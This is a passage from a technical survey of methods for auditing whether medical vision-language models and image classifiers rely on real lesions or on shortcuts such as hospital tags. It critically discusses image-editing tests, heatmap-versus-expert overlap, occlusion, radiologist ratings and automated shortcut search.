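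Passing the filters doesn't entirely rule out a shortcut. Suppose a model associates a collapsed lung with the drain that doctors insert to treat it, and the drain runs through the expert's box. If RadEdit removes both the collapsed lung and the drain, the model's answer changes and the case passes, although the original answer may have depended only on the drain.

Xiong and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about the cases that failed. MedFocus's boxes generally overlapped more with the expert's when a case had passed than when the model was right but had failed an editing filter. Low overlap may not be a reliable warning for auditors, however, because the cases that passed also tended to have larger boxes, which raise the overlap on their own. On ImaGenome, findings that spanned more than two regions made up 44.7% of the cases that passed, compared with 27.8% of the original questions.

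### Answers that persist after a lesion is erased

Gurram and colleagues tested no heatmaps, but their results show how often current VLMs give an answer that doesn't depend on the visible lesion. They used 507 cases from colonoscopy, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT, of which 219 showed a lesion with an expert outline. Between late October and late November 2026 they put the original, erased and control-edited images to nine commercial VLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These are the results for five of them, and for a small model, MedScope-4B, that the researchers trained on images of the same kind:

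| Model | Lesion images correct (%) | Finding reported after erasure (%) | Finding reported on lesion-free images (%) | Evidence sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-4-argon | 87.4 | 41.1 | 9.0 | 0.470 |
| claude-sonnet-5-5 | 87.0 | 48.4 | 16.7 | 0.402 |
| claude-opus-5-5 | 86.3 | 53.9 | 23.6 | 0.329 |
| gpt-6-astra | 88.6 | 58.9 | 27.8 | 0.306 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 86.8 | 61.6 | 27.8 | 0.269 |
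| MedScope-4B | 84.9 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 0.758 |

All nine commercial models reported the finding on at least 41% of the erased images. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this problem. For example, gemini-4-argon and gemini-3.8-flash were almost equally accurate on images with a lesion, but differed by 20 percentage points when the lesion was erased.

The wording alone did not produce these answers. When the researchers replaced 183 of the images with a plain grey one, none of the nine models produced a finding, and all returned requests for a better image. Something else in the picture must have contributed, such as the organ, an instrument, or a remnant of the lesion. A test that only removes the whole image would have missed the problem.

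Remnants of the erased findings explain some of these reports. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erased images without knowing which images had been edited, and judged 20 to be free of the finding. The commercial models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time on those 20 (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 56.1) and 64.6% of the time on the other 16. The sample is small, only one specialist reviewed each type of image, and the gastroenterologist is one of the paper's authors. The specialists also saw a finding in 5 of 36 unedited images that were supposed to have none.

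Suppose a model answers "yes" for a colonoscopy image both before and after an editor erases the polyp, and its heatmap for the original image highlights the polyp. The heatmap could still be right, because the model may have used the polyp in the original image and the surroundings in the edited one. Or it may have used the surroundings both times. The edit shows that the answer didn't depend on the polyp being there, but the polyp could still have contributed to the original answer. A second heatmap, for the edited image, might help an auditor see what else the model relies on.

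A model can learn to respond correctly to erasures without getting better at recognising polyps, so MedScope-4B's low figure also shows a limit of testing with edited images. Gurram and colleagues went on to use 103 pairs of unedited frames, each pair from the same colonoscopy video, with a polyp visible in only one frame. They compared how often each model denied a polyp in the polyp-free frames and in the polyp frames. The gap between the two rates was 0.243 for MedScope-4B, exactly the same as for the model it started from, and 0.466 for gemini-4-argon. Training a later version on unedited frames as well raised the gap to 0.612 on videos from a new hospital, but its lead over gemini-4-argon, which reached 0.526 on those videos, was not statistically significant.

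Erasure also works for only some findings. The researchers excluded diffuse findings on chest X-rays and lesions that filled more than 20% of the image. An enlarged heart can't be erased. An editor would have to shrink it and invent the lung behind it, and a specialist would have to confirm that the result looked normal.

### Replacing the whole image

An auditor without a reliable editor can still replace the image. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, do this in several ways: with a plain grey picture, with the same picture cut into patches and shuffled, with no picture, and with a similar picture from the dataset that has a different answer. They compared four versions of one VLM on 400 medical questions. One version had extra training on text questions and another on questions with images. A third, CORAL, is their own. The table gives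 the accuracy in percent:

| Model | Real image | Grey image | Shuffled image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 34.5 |
| Trained on text questions | 56.3 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 47.0 |
| Trained on image questions | 58.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 | 54.8 |
| CORAL | 63.3 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 50.8 |

The version trained on image questions lost only 4 points when given no image, so it seems to have learned a lot from that training about which answers are likely. But it lost 12.5 points when given a grey image. As in Lotfinia and colleagues' tests, how much the model appears to rely on the image depends heavily on what replaces it.

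In a separate test on ten benchmarks, swapping in the most similar image with a different answer lowered scores by at most 6.5 points on medical questions but by 48 to 61 points on general ones. Zafar and colleagues attribute this difference to medical answers being less well grounded in the image, but the way replacements were chosen may also explain it. The two images had to have different answers in the dataset, but those answers may belong to different questions. For example, if the original question is whether the heart is enlarged and the answer is "yes", the replacement could be an X-ray whose recorded answer is "no" because it shows no fracture. That X-ray could also show an enlarged heart, so "yes" would still be correct. Some of the image pairs the researchers assembled for training had a similarity of 1.00, so they may have been the same image attached to two questions.

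The same rule affects CORAL. During training it received a reward of 1 for a correct answer $a^*$ and a further 0.5 if its answer changed when the similar image $x^-$ replaced the real image $x$:

$$r=\mathbf 1[\hat a(x)=a^*]+0.5\cdot\mathbf 1[\hat a(x)\neq\hat a(x^-)].$$

If the right answer was the same for both images, the second term rewarded a mistake. The share of questions CORAL got wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one fell from 14% to 6%. But it gave the same answer to both images 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original model, so by that measure it had become less sensitive to the image.

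### Relations and attention

Editing the question as well as the image can reveal whether a model checks a relation or only matches words to objects. For example, if an X-ray shows a device on the left, a model that checks the position should say "yes" to "Is the device on the left?" and "no" to "Is the device on the right?", and both answers should reverse when an editor moves the device to the right. A model that only looks for a device will say "yes" all four times. Editing the question also leaves no visual traces.

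*V-SEAM* has 12,647 questions, including 1,950 about positions and 2,995 about actions, such as whether a woman is holding her skis. Wang, Hu and Jiang kept a case only if the model answered correctly at first and changed its answer after the edit. This suits their purpose of tracing how two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, process the edited detail. But it removes the cases an auditor would want, in which a model ignored the relation.

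They restored the model's internal values from the original image, one layer at a time, while it processed the edited image, and measured how far the original answer recovered. Information about objects mattered in earlier layers than information about attributes and relations. They also switched off individual attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention weights. "Positive" heads are those that most reduced the probability of correct answers when switched off, while "negative" heads are those that most increased the probability of the right answer where the model had been wrong.

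When LLaVA answered questions about animals, the ten most positive heads placed 83.8% of their attention inside the box around the object, and the ten most negative heads placed 7.1% there. An attention map averaged over all heads mixes the two kinds. Removing the ten positive heads lowered accuracy on the animal questions only from 96.5% to 95.3%, so other heads evidently carried much of the same information. Even a map made only from heads that focus on the right object would therefore reveal little about how much the answer depended on those heads.

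### Editing what a written explanation cites

Many VLMs can also explain an answer in words, and edits can test these explanations. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) ask a model for an answer and an explanation, then edit what the explanation cites. If it cites a stop sign's octagonal shape, they change the shape. Software checks that the change is mostly confined to the target, and a language model judges whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited picture. The answer can stay the same if other evidence still supports it, but the explanation must stop citing what was removed. On 300 image-question pairs, the best of six VLMs, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed both checks about 60% of the time, and the others 44% to 57%. Unlike a heatmap, a written explanation can name a shape or colour, which gives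 the editor a precise target. But the test covers only what the explanation mentions. If a model relied on a hospital tag but its explanation cited the heart, the editor would change the heart and leave the tag. A heatmap could highlight the tag even if the explanation omitted it. Ding and colleagues therefore treat a failure as evidence of unfaithfulness, but don't take a pass as proof of faithfulness.

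## Comparing highlighted regions with expert judgement

Researchers rely heavily on comparing heatmaps with regions that specialists have already marked, because this is much easier than editing X-rays convincingly. Editing requires a good tool and a specialist to check the result, whereas public datasets already contain thousands of marked regions. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, uses such regions to compare a self-explaining chest X-ray classifier with a standard one explained by Grad-CAM.

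### Overlap measures and their controls

Researchers compare attribution maps with an expert's mask using overlap (usually called intersection over union, or IoU), the share of attribution mass inside the mask, and the pointing game. The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel. An image is a hit if that pixel lies inside the mask, and the hit rate is the percentage of images that are hits.

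The three measures can disagree about the same map. Suppose a radiologist's outline of the heart covers 20% of the X-ray:

| Heatmap | IoU | Pointing game | Mass inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even across the whole image | 0.20 | Hit 20% of the time | 0.20 |
| Only the edge of the heart (2% of the image) | 0.10 | Hit | 1.00 |
| Only the hospital tag | 0 | Miss | 0 |
| 5% on one pixel of the heart, 95% spread over the tag | About 0 | Hit | 0.05 |

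The even map has twice the IoU of the map that marks only the heart's edge, although the edge may be what a model needs to judge the heart's width. The map in the last row counts as a hit in the pointing game even though nearly all of its attribution is on the tag.

These scores mean little until the tester knows what an uninformative map would score. The simplest control is a box of the same size at a random position. The size has to match because a larger box catches more attribution wherever it is. But a random box is easy to beat on chest X-rays, where the heart is always in roughly the same place and the corners are mostly empty. A map that highlights the middle of every image would beat it without containing any information about the individual patient.

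Shifting the expert's box a short distance gives a harder control, since the shifted box usually still covers part of the chest. A map that scores higher on the original box than on the shifted one has located the finding fairly precisely. However, the two boxes may overlap, which narrows the gap between the scores even for a good map. Each map can also be scored against the mask from a different X-ray. That score reflects the finding's typical position but not its position in this patient.

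Even so, software that finds the heart in any X-ray would pass all of these controls without using the audited model.

### What agreement and disagreement can mean

An auditor who compares a heatmap with an expert's region wants to learn about the model, but the result also depends on the map:

| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| **The model relied on valid evidence** | Highlights the heart and agrees with the expert | Can highlight anything. If it misses the heart, a sound model looks suspect |
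| **The model relied on a shortcut** | Highlights the tag and disagrees with the expert | Can highlight anything. If it lands on the heart, the shortcut stays hidden |

Agreement and disagreement are each possible in three of the four cells. A faithful map of a shortcut, the case auditors most want to find, gets the same poor score as a bad map of a sound model. MedGround-Bench avoids this confusion by keeping only cases in the top row.

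The table is also based on the assumption that valid evidence lies inside the expert's region, but a model that compares the heart with the chest also needs the edges of the chest, which may lie outside that region.

Agreement with experts is even less informative when the model was trained to produce it. *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (2026) presents Gaze-X, a VLM trained on recordings of where five radiologists looked while reading chest X-rays, with the aim of aligning its focus with diagnostically relevant regions. If maps from such a model match a radiologist's gaze, the model may read X-rays in a similar way, or it may have learned to reproduce the gaze pattern while its answers depend on something else.

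### Where people and models look

Researchers have compared highlighted regions with human judgement since the early models for answering questions about photographs. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) recruited about 800 online workers to show which parts of a photograph mattered for a question. Each worker saw a blurred photograph, the question and the correct answer, and sharpened as few regions as possible so that someone else could answer. Other people then answered correctly 78.7% of the time from the partly sharpened photographs and 80.0% from the originals, so the chosen regions contained nearly all the information a person needed.

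Das and colleagues reduced the human maps and the models' attention maps to 14-by-14 grids, ranked the cells in each grid and correlated the rankings. They also included a program that predicts where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds. It receives neither the question nor anything from the models.

| Source of the map | Correlation with human maps | After removing centre-biased human maps |
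|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Free-viewing program | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | Not reported |

On the full set, maps from the program that did not use the question correlated with the human maps almost twice as strongly as the best model's attention maps did. Much of that correlation came from the centre of the picture. People tend to ask about whatever is in the middle, so a map that highlights only the centre correlated at 0.458 with the human maps. When Das and colleagues removed the human maps that correlated positively with this centre map, the program's correlation fell below zero, and the models' correlations were higher but still very low.

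Choosing a different control thus reversed the ranking. These particular models' attention weights determine which image features go into the answer, so the maps are not purely post-hoc and the low correlations probably reveal something about the models. But the human maps show regions that are sufficient for a person to answer the question. A model might need only part of such a region, or might use different but equally valid evidence.

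### Radiologists as a benchmark

For chest X-rays, the standard reference is CheXlocalize, a dataset of radiologists' outlines for ten findings. The accompanying paper compares seven attribution methods with human performance. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others independently outlined the same findings. Their agreement with the reference outlines provided a human score to compare with the attribution maps' scores. The models were image-only convolutional classifiers, combined in groups of 30.

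Grad-CAM with a DenseNet-121 network generally did best, but its average IoU was 24.0% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 18.2 to 29.6) and its hit rate was 29.4% below (23.1 to 35.5). The IoU gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Small findings and those with complicated shapes were the hardest to locate. The low resolution of the Grad-CAM maps explains some of this difficulty. The maps had 14 by 14 cells and the X-rays were typically about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered roughly 140 pixels in each direction.

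The human benchmark was far from perfect, as the three radiologists' highest average IoU with the reference was 0.72, for enlarged hearts. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, and more than double theirs on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). That gap is probably due more to the difficulty of drawing the borders of a consolidation than to better localization by Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding.

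The result for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, shows how hard it is to interpret a low score. The classifier detected them with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect, but its maps had an IoU of 0.163, and their peaks landed on a device only 35.5% of the time. Coarse maps may be bad at marking thin tubes. The classifier may also have used heart-monitor wires as a shortcut, since patients with tubes often have those too. Such a classifier could be just as accurate, but a faithful map of it would miss the radiologists' outlines, because they were told to leave out wires and external stickers. The overlap scores can't distinguish between these explanations, as the dataset's creators acknowledge for poor localisation in general.

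They also found that maps overlapped more with the reference when the classifier was more confident (a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings), and suggested that heatmaps may be safer to use for confident positive predictions. This advice could be misleading when a model relies on a spurious feature. For example, a model that has learned to rely on a hospital tag will be confident whenever the tag is present.

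### Attention maps from medical VLMs

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) combine expert-marked regions with a direct test of what changes a VLM's answer. They tested the original MedGemma-4B and two versions further trained to give the same answer when a question is reworded. The training adapted only layers 15 to 19 in one version ("targeted") and all 34 layers in the other ("full"). They also tested LLaVA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-8B and the chest X-ray specialist CheXagent, along with two image-only classifiers as positive controls, meaning models on which the tests ought to succeed.

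For 637 PadChest X-rays with radiologists' boxes, they took the attention from the last text token to the 256 image patches, averaged it over heads and over layers 10 to 20, and kept the top tenth of patches. For the original MedGemma, coverage was 0.037 (95% confidence interval 0.031 to 0.044) for the true box, 0.042 for a shifted box, 0.048 for a box of random size and 0.052 for a random box far from the finding. The shifted box's coverage lies within the true box's interval, so the data don't show that attention avoids the finding, but the map located the finding no better than chance. If coverage means the share of a box that the highlighted patches fill, scattering them at random would give about 0.10. On that reading, most of the strongest attention lies outside all four kinds of box. The pattern was the same for other groups of layers.

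A further comparison used 643 outlines from CheXlocalize. With every attribution method, at most 22% of a VLM's attribution fell inside the radiologists' masks. Hit rates, which measure how often the attribution peak falls inside a mask, varied widely. Gradient-weighted attention reached up to 51% on MedGemma, while attention rollout scored 0.3% and Qwen's raw attention 0%. Randomly placed peaks would hit a mask more often than the peaks from the last two did, so those peaks were probably in much the same irrelevant place on every X-ray.

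#### Comparing attention with occlusion

Neither test shows whether the maps are faithful. To check this, Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each of the 256 patches (64 for Qwen) in turn with a grey fill and recorded how far the model's margin for its answer fell. They then correlated each patch's attention with this fall. They repeated the test for the MedGemma models on 300 questions from VinDr-CXR. The last two columns give the share of the occlusion effect and of the attention that lay inside the PadChest boxes.

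| Model | Correlation, PadChest | Correlation, VinDr-CXR | Occlusion effect in the box | Attention in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | +0.061 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, targeted | −0.050 | +0.061 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, full | −0.168 | +0.053 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | Not reported | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | Not reported | 0.005 | 0.066 |

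The paper describes the PadChest results as anti-correlation, but the safer reading is that attention reveals almost nothing about which patches affect the answer when hidden. Although the confidence intervals exclude zero, a correlation of −0.168 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings, and the sign flips on VinDr-CXR. On PadChest, correlations with the absolute size of the change, which also counts patches that weighed against the answer, were more strongly negative, ranging from −0.18 to −0.28 for raw attention, attention rollout, gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients.

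LLaVA-RAD is the only model with a positive correlation on PadChest, but its heatmaps are the least useful. It gave the same answer with and without the image 99.1% of the time, and hiding patches had almost no effect on its output, so the signal its attention matched was very faint. An auditor who saw only the correlation might conclude that LLaVA-RAD has the most faithful maps, even though its answers came almost entirely from the text.

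The extra training shows that plausibility can improve without faithfulness. It raised the hit rate of MedGemma's raw attention on CheXlocalize from 7.2% to 42.9%. On PadChest, however, the correlation between attention and occlusion went from −0.098 in the original model to −0.168 in the fully adapted version. The adapted version's answers also matched the ones it gave from the text alone up to 77.9% of the time. A radiologist would probably find its maps more convincing, but the occlusion test gives no evidence that they describe the model any better.

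The last two columns of the table also make the box test harder to interpret. Qwen's attention was nearly uniform in the examples shown. If it was similar throughout, the 19.8% of it that fell in the boxes is roughly the share of the image the boxes cover, so MedGemma's occlusion effect was no more concentrated in the boxes than expected by chance. Even a perfectly faithful map of MedGemma would then have matched the radiologists' boxes poorly, and the poor overlap would reflect the model's behaviour as much as the quality of the heatmaps. This estimate is rough because the Qwen and MedGemma figures come from different numbers of X-rays and different grids.

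#### The occlusion reference

Hiding one small patch at a time can make a map that correctly highlights a large finding look unfaithful. An enlarged heart, for example, spans dozens of patches, and its width is still easy to judge with any one of them missing.

The results for RISE, which hides many patches at once, suggest this concern is real. RISE also measures how masking changes the output, so one would expect it to agree at least moderately with the occlusion scores, but its correlation with them was about 0.01. Sadanandan and Behzadan explain that the models barely responded to random masks, which left the RISE maps nearly uniform. But if large random masks hardly change the answer, the small changes from hiding single patches may be mostly noise, which no attribution method could predict. The researchers also tried other fills and found no positive correlation, which rules out an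 artefact of the fill but not redundancy between patches.

CheXagent does not expose the attention the study needed, so the study hid the whole radiologist's box and compared the effect with hiding a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the box lowered the margin more than hiding the random region did, by 0.568 with a grey fill and 0.692 with blur. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero. This test needs no heatmap and addresses the auditor's question more directly, because it shows whether the answer depends on the region the expert marked. The results also show that a model can have a detectable dependence on that region in one dataset but not in another.

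### How much the positive control supports

Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that the heatmaps are at fault, not the tests, because the two image-only classifiers pass the same protocol. The figures for one of them, a DenseNet explained by Grad-CAM, do not fit this very well:

| Test | DenseNet with Grad-CAM | Best VLM result |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate on CheXlocalize | 37.5% | 51% |
| Mass inside the mask | 0.209 | 0.214 |
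| Gain over random in the insertion test | 0.024 | At most 0.024 in size |
| Correlation with patch occlusion | Not reported | +0.137 |

On the overlap measures, the best VLM maps did as well as the control or better. The evidence for the classifiers is that they beat shuffled controls with $p<0.0001$ on every measure, but with 643 outlines, a modest gap is enough to reach that level. If beating a shuffled control counts as passing, some of the VLM maps passed too. The DenseNet's hit rate was 12.5 percentage points above its shuffled control, while gradient-weighted attention on one version of MedGemma was 17.1 points above its own. On the fully adapted MedGemma, the same method beat its controls on at least one measure for eight of the ten findings, and the other two findings had only eight images and one image.

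The insertion test does not separate the models any better. Revealing patches in the order of the DenseNet's map gave an area of 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. Sadanandan and Behzadan call this gain a real effect and the VLMs' effects uniformly small, but the gain equals the upper limit they report for the VLMs. The difference from random order may be statistically reliable for the DenseNet and not for the VLMs, but it is too small to support a claim that one kind of heatmap is faithful and the other is not.

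The most important omission from the table is the correlation for patch occlusion, the part of the study that tests faithfulness. The paper doesn't report it for either classifier. Readers therefore can't tell from these results whether a good map of a model that uses the right region would have passed. It might have failed too, because single-patch occlusion works poorly for large findings.

The contrast with the classifiers does hold for attention rollout and for the raw attention of Qwen and LLaVA-RAD, whose hit rates were close to zero. The study is also good evidence for its narrow practical claim that a convincing attention map on a chest X-ray doesn't establish what the model used. It is much weaker evidence that every heatmap from these VLMs is unfaithful. Running the occlusion test on the DenseNet and hiding larger groups of patches would show how much of the failure comes from the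 maps.

### What radiologists made of the maps

Experts can also rate heatmaps directly. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) had experts rate heatmaps from a system that detects a group of muscle diseases on MRI scans. The system takes no text, and "multimodal" refers to its two image networks, one for the whole scan and one for local detail. It was 94.8% accurate in cross-validation on 1,371 images.

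Seven radiologists with one to nine years of experience marked the diseased areas on five scans, then rated the system's heatmaps for those scans. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. They complained that the maps highlighted areas outside the muscles, were too generic, and lacked symmetry where they expected highlights on both sides of the body. A minority called individual maps meaningful or fairly useful. Five said they distrusted the system as a whole, and two said they tended to distrust it.

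The radiologists' markings varied widely. On the fifth scan, 80% of the heatmap's mass fell inside the reference outline drawn by a senior radiologist, but the share that fell inside each of the seven radiologists' own markings ranged from 0 to 84%. An auditor who consulted only one of the seven could have concluded that the heatmap matched expert judgement closely, partly or not at all.

Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also report a measure on which the heatmaps beat five of the seven radiologists. It is the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside the reference outline, using as many pixels as the outline contains. This favours heatmaps, which rank every pixel, so the result does not show that the system located the disease better than the radiologists did. One radiologist's marking lay 97% inside the outline but scored only 0.25, presumably because it was much smaller than the outline.

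The radiologists may have detected a shortcut or just bad heatmaps, and an ablation test gives little reason to trust the maps. Blurring the highest-scoring areas first lowered the predicted probability almost as much as blurring the lowest-scoring areas first, with an average difference of 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. The highlights outside the muscles are therefore poor evidence that the model used those areas. The model could also have relied on something spread across the whole scan, in which case the order of blurring would hardly matter.

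The dataset contains one possible shortcut, the type of MRI scan. Disease appeared in 53% of the T1 images and 30% of the STIR images, and a model can easily tell the two types apart from their overall appearance. Guessing from the type alone would be right only about 60% of the time, compared with 57% for always answering "healthy", so this shortcut could explain very little of the system's accuracy. However, neither a heatmap nor a radiologist's outline would reveal this kind of cue.

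The ratings also can't show how much the maps caused the distrust, because every radiologist saw them. The 200-person study of planted shortcuts, by contrast, had a group that saw only the model's predictions. With seven participants and five scans, the radiologist study is best read as a collection of informed objections, some of which may be wrong about the model. One radiologist praised a map for marking the healthier part of a muscle because this helped to identify the diseased part, and a model might use healthy tissue for comparison in the same way.

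### When disagreement points to a shortcut

The value of an expert's objection depends mainly on how often the attribution method is faithful. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of a model's answers rest on a shortcut, that a map is faithful with probability $q$, and that an unfaithful map happens to agree with the expert with probability $c$. If faithful maps agree exactly when the evidence is valid, then

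$$P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{disagreement})=\frac{\pi\,[q+(1-q)(1-c)]}{\pi\,q+(1-q)(1-c)}.$$

With $\pi=0.1$ and $c=0.5$, disagreement raises the probability of a shortcut from 10% to 12% if one map in ten is faithful, to 25% if half are, and to 68% if nine in ten are. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why an auditor should test the method on the model in question before showing its maps to a specialist. If hiding the highlighted regions changes the answer no more than hiding random ones, asking a specialist to review the maps is probably not worthwhile. The probability $q$ also depends on the kind of shortcut. In the planted-shortcut experiments, the maps marked visible tags far better than blur, so disagreement should be more informative when the suspected shortcut is a tag.

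The region an expert draws also depends on the question asked. An expert asked to locate the finding might outline only the heart, but an auditor needs to know which parts of the image could legitimately affect the answer. Highlights outside this wider region are more suspicious than highlights that are only outside the heart. If several specialists draw the wider region and differ as much as the radiologists in the myopathy study, a mismatch between the highlights and any one specialist's region means little.

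A specialist's objection to a map is more useful when it identifies a feature that an auditor can test. "Too generic" doesn't do this, but "the map keeps highlighting the hospital tag" does, especially if it happens on many X-rays and for different patients. The auditor can then remove the tag from the images and, as a control, make a similar edit elsewhere. If only removing the tag changes the model's answers, the specialist still has to judge whether the tag has any valid connection to the diagnosis.

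If the answers don't change, the model may still be using the tag but have enough other evidence to give the same answers without it. The auditor can repeat the edit in cases where the other evidence is weak, such as X-rays with a borderline heart size paired with a neutral question.

Better overlap with the experts' regions after retraining would not show that the model has stopped relying on the spurious feature. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) studied training methods that use expert masks to discourage such reliance. The methods improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data, but the improvement did not correspond closely to how far attribution had moved towards the experts' regions. The paper suggests that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image.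 A hospital that retrains its model to keep its heatmaps on the heart would therefore need to repeat the edits to the tag, even if radiologists approve of the new heatmaps.

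## Searching trained models for shortcuts nobody planted

An auditor can test whether a model relies on a hospital tag by removing the tag, but only after somebody has thought to check for it. Nobody has a list of the shortcuts in a model already in use. This is the usual situation in practice, and the one where search methods are hardest to evaluate. Further tests can confirm or reject a feature that a search proposes, but if the search proposes nothing, researchers can't tell whether the model has no shortcuts or the search failed to find them. They can therefore estimate how many of the proposed features are real shortcuts, but not how many shortcuts the search missed.

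### A tag on horse photographs

Feature attribution owes some of its reputation to early cases in which it seemed to solve this problem. In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both had high test accuracy, but their heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation differed for some horse pictures. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps were brightest in the lower left corner, over a tag giving the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

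The heatmaps only suggested that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, but editing the images confirmed it. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score and hardly changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from car to horse.

Comparing the two models also made the heatmaps more informative. Heatmaps often mark a tag that a model ignores, but here the same attribution method marked the tag for one model and the horse for the other. However, the two models work so differently that their heatmaps might have differed anyway.

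Nobody can read thousands of heatmaps this closely, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also introduced SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). It shrinks the maps to a common size, groups similar ones, and shows a person examples from each distinct group. The horse maps formed four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags in upright pictures; and tags in wide pictures.

SpRAy then exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when inspecting maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so software had padded the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network seemed to use it as a cue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed this. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (2026) offers tools for this kind of analysis and recreates the horse example.

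SpRAy compares the positions of bright areas, which is presumably why the tag formed two groups. A tag in a different place in every X-ray might not form a group.

### Marks outside the lungs

The other famous case is COVID-19 detection from X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained classifiers the same way as several published detectors. In their first dataset, the 408 positive X-rays came from scientific figures and websites, while the 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single US hospital, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label. The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a different source.

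Their heatmaps used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, the shoulders, and the letters marking the patient's left or right side.

To test the letters' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 in the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 in the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that none matched the letters' effect in the positive image and four did in the negative one. Separately, moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray raised the log odds by 6.57.

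These effect sizes are for individual images, so they show that the marks can drive an answer, but not how often they do. Random patches also rarely contain sharp white letters, so letters from another X-ray with the same label would have been a stricter control. Still, the two images showed opposite effects, so the disturbance alone is unlikely to have caused them. The evidence about the diaphragm is weaker because it comes mainly from the heatmaps.

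DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. It changed the letters and the image edges, but also the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease. The classifiers reliably gave the redrawn images the opposite label, but because the redrawing changes many features at once, this doesn't show which of them mattered. Good results at a new hospital wouldn't have ruled out shortcuts either, because the researchers found that some, such as the patient's position, carry over from one dataset to another.

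Some later work has stopped at the first step. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), heatmaps for correctly detected cases highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations. The paper describes these highlights as possible signs of reliance on shortcuts, and the maps alone cannot support a stronger claim.

### RaVL

In the horse and COVID-19 cases, a person looked at heatmaps, guessed a feature and tested it. Researchers have tried to automate the guessing step for VLMs. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) ran an object detector over a dataset and ranked the objects by how much CLIP's accuracy differed between images with and without them. CLIP was worse at recognising a baby's pacifier in pictures without a baby. A person still had to decide which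 differences were spurious, since a model may also do worse when a relevant feature is missing, such as a taxi's yellow colour.

RaVL does not need names for the objects. Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RAVL*, designed it for CLIP-like models that someone has fine-tuned for a particular field. It requires a set of images with correct labels and works in four steps:

1. Classify each image by matching it to the text of the labels. Cut the image into regions and classify each region in the same way.
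2. Group regions that the model represents similarly. One cluster might contain hospital tags and another might contain hearts.
3. For each cluster $c$, take the misclassified images that contain it, using only labels on which the model does worse when $c$ is present. In each image, find the region that best matches the wrong answer. The influence score is the share of these regions that belong to $c$, taken for the label where it is highest. Discard clusters that score below 0.25.
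4. Rank the remaining clusters by how much accuracy differs between images with and without them:

$$G_c=\sum_y w_y\,\big|p_{\text{in}}^y-p_{\text{out}}^y\big|,\qquad w_y=\frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}}^y,n_{\text{out}}^y)}{n_{\text{in}}^y+n_{\text{out}}^y}.$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}^y$ is the accuracy on the $n_{\text{in}}^y$ images with label $y$ that contain the cluster, and $p_{\text{out}}^y$ is the accuracy on the $n_{\text{out}}^y$ images with label $y$ that don't.

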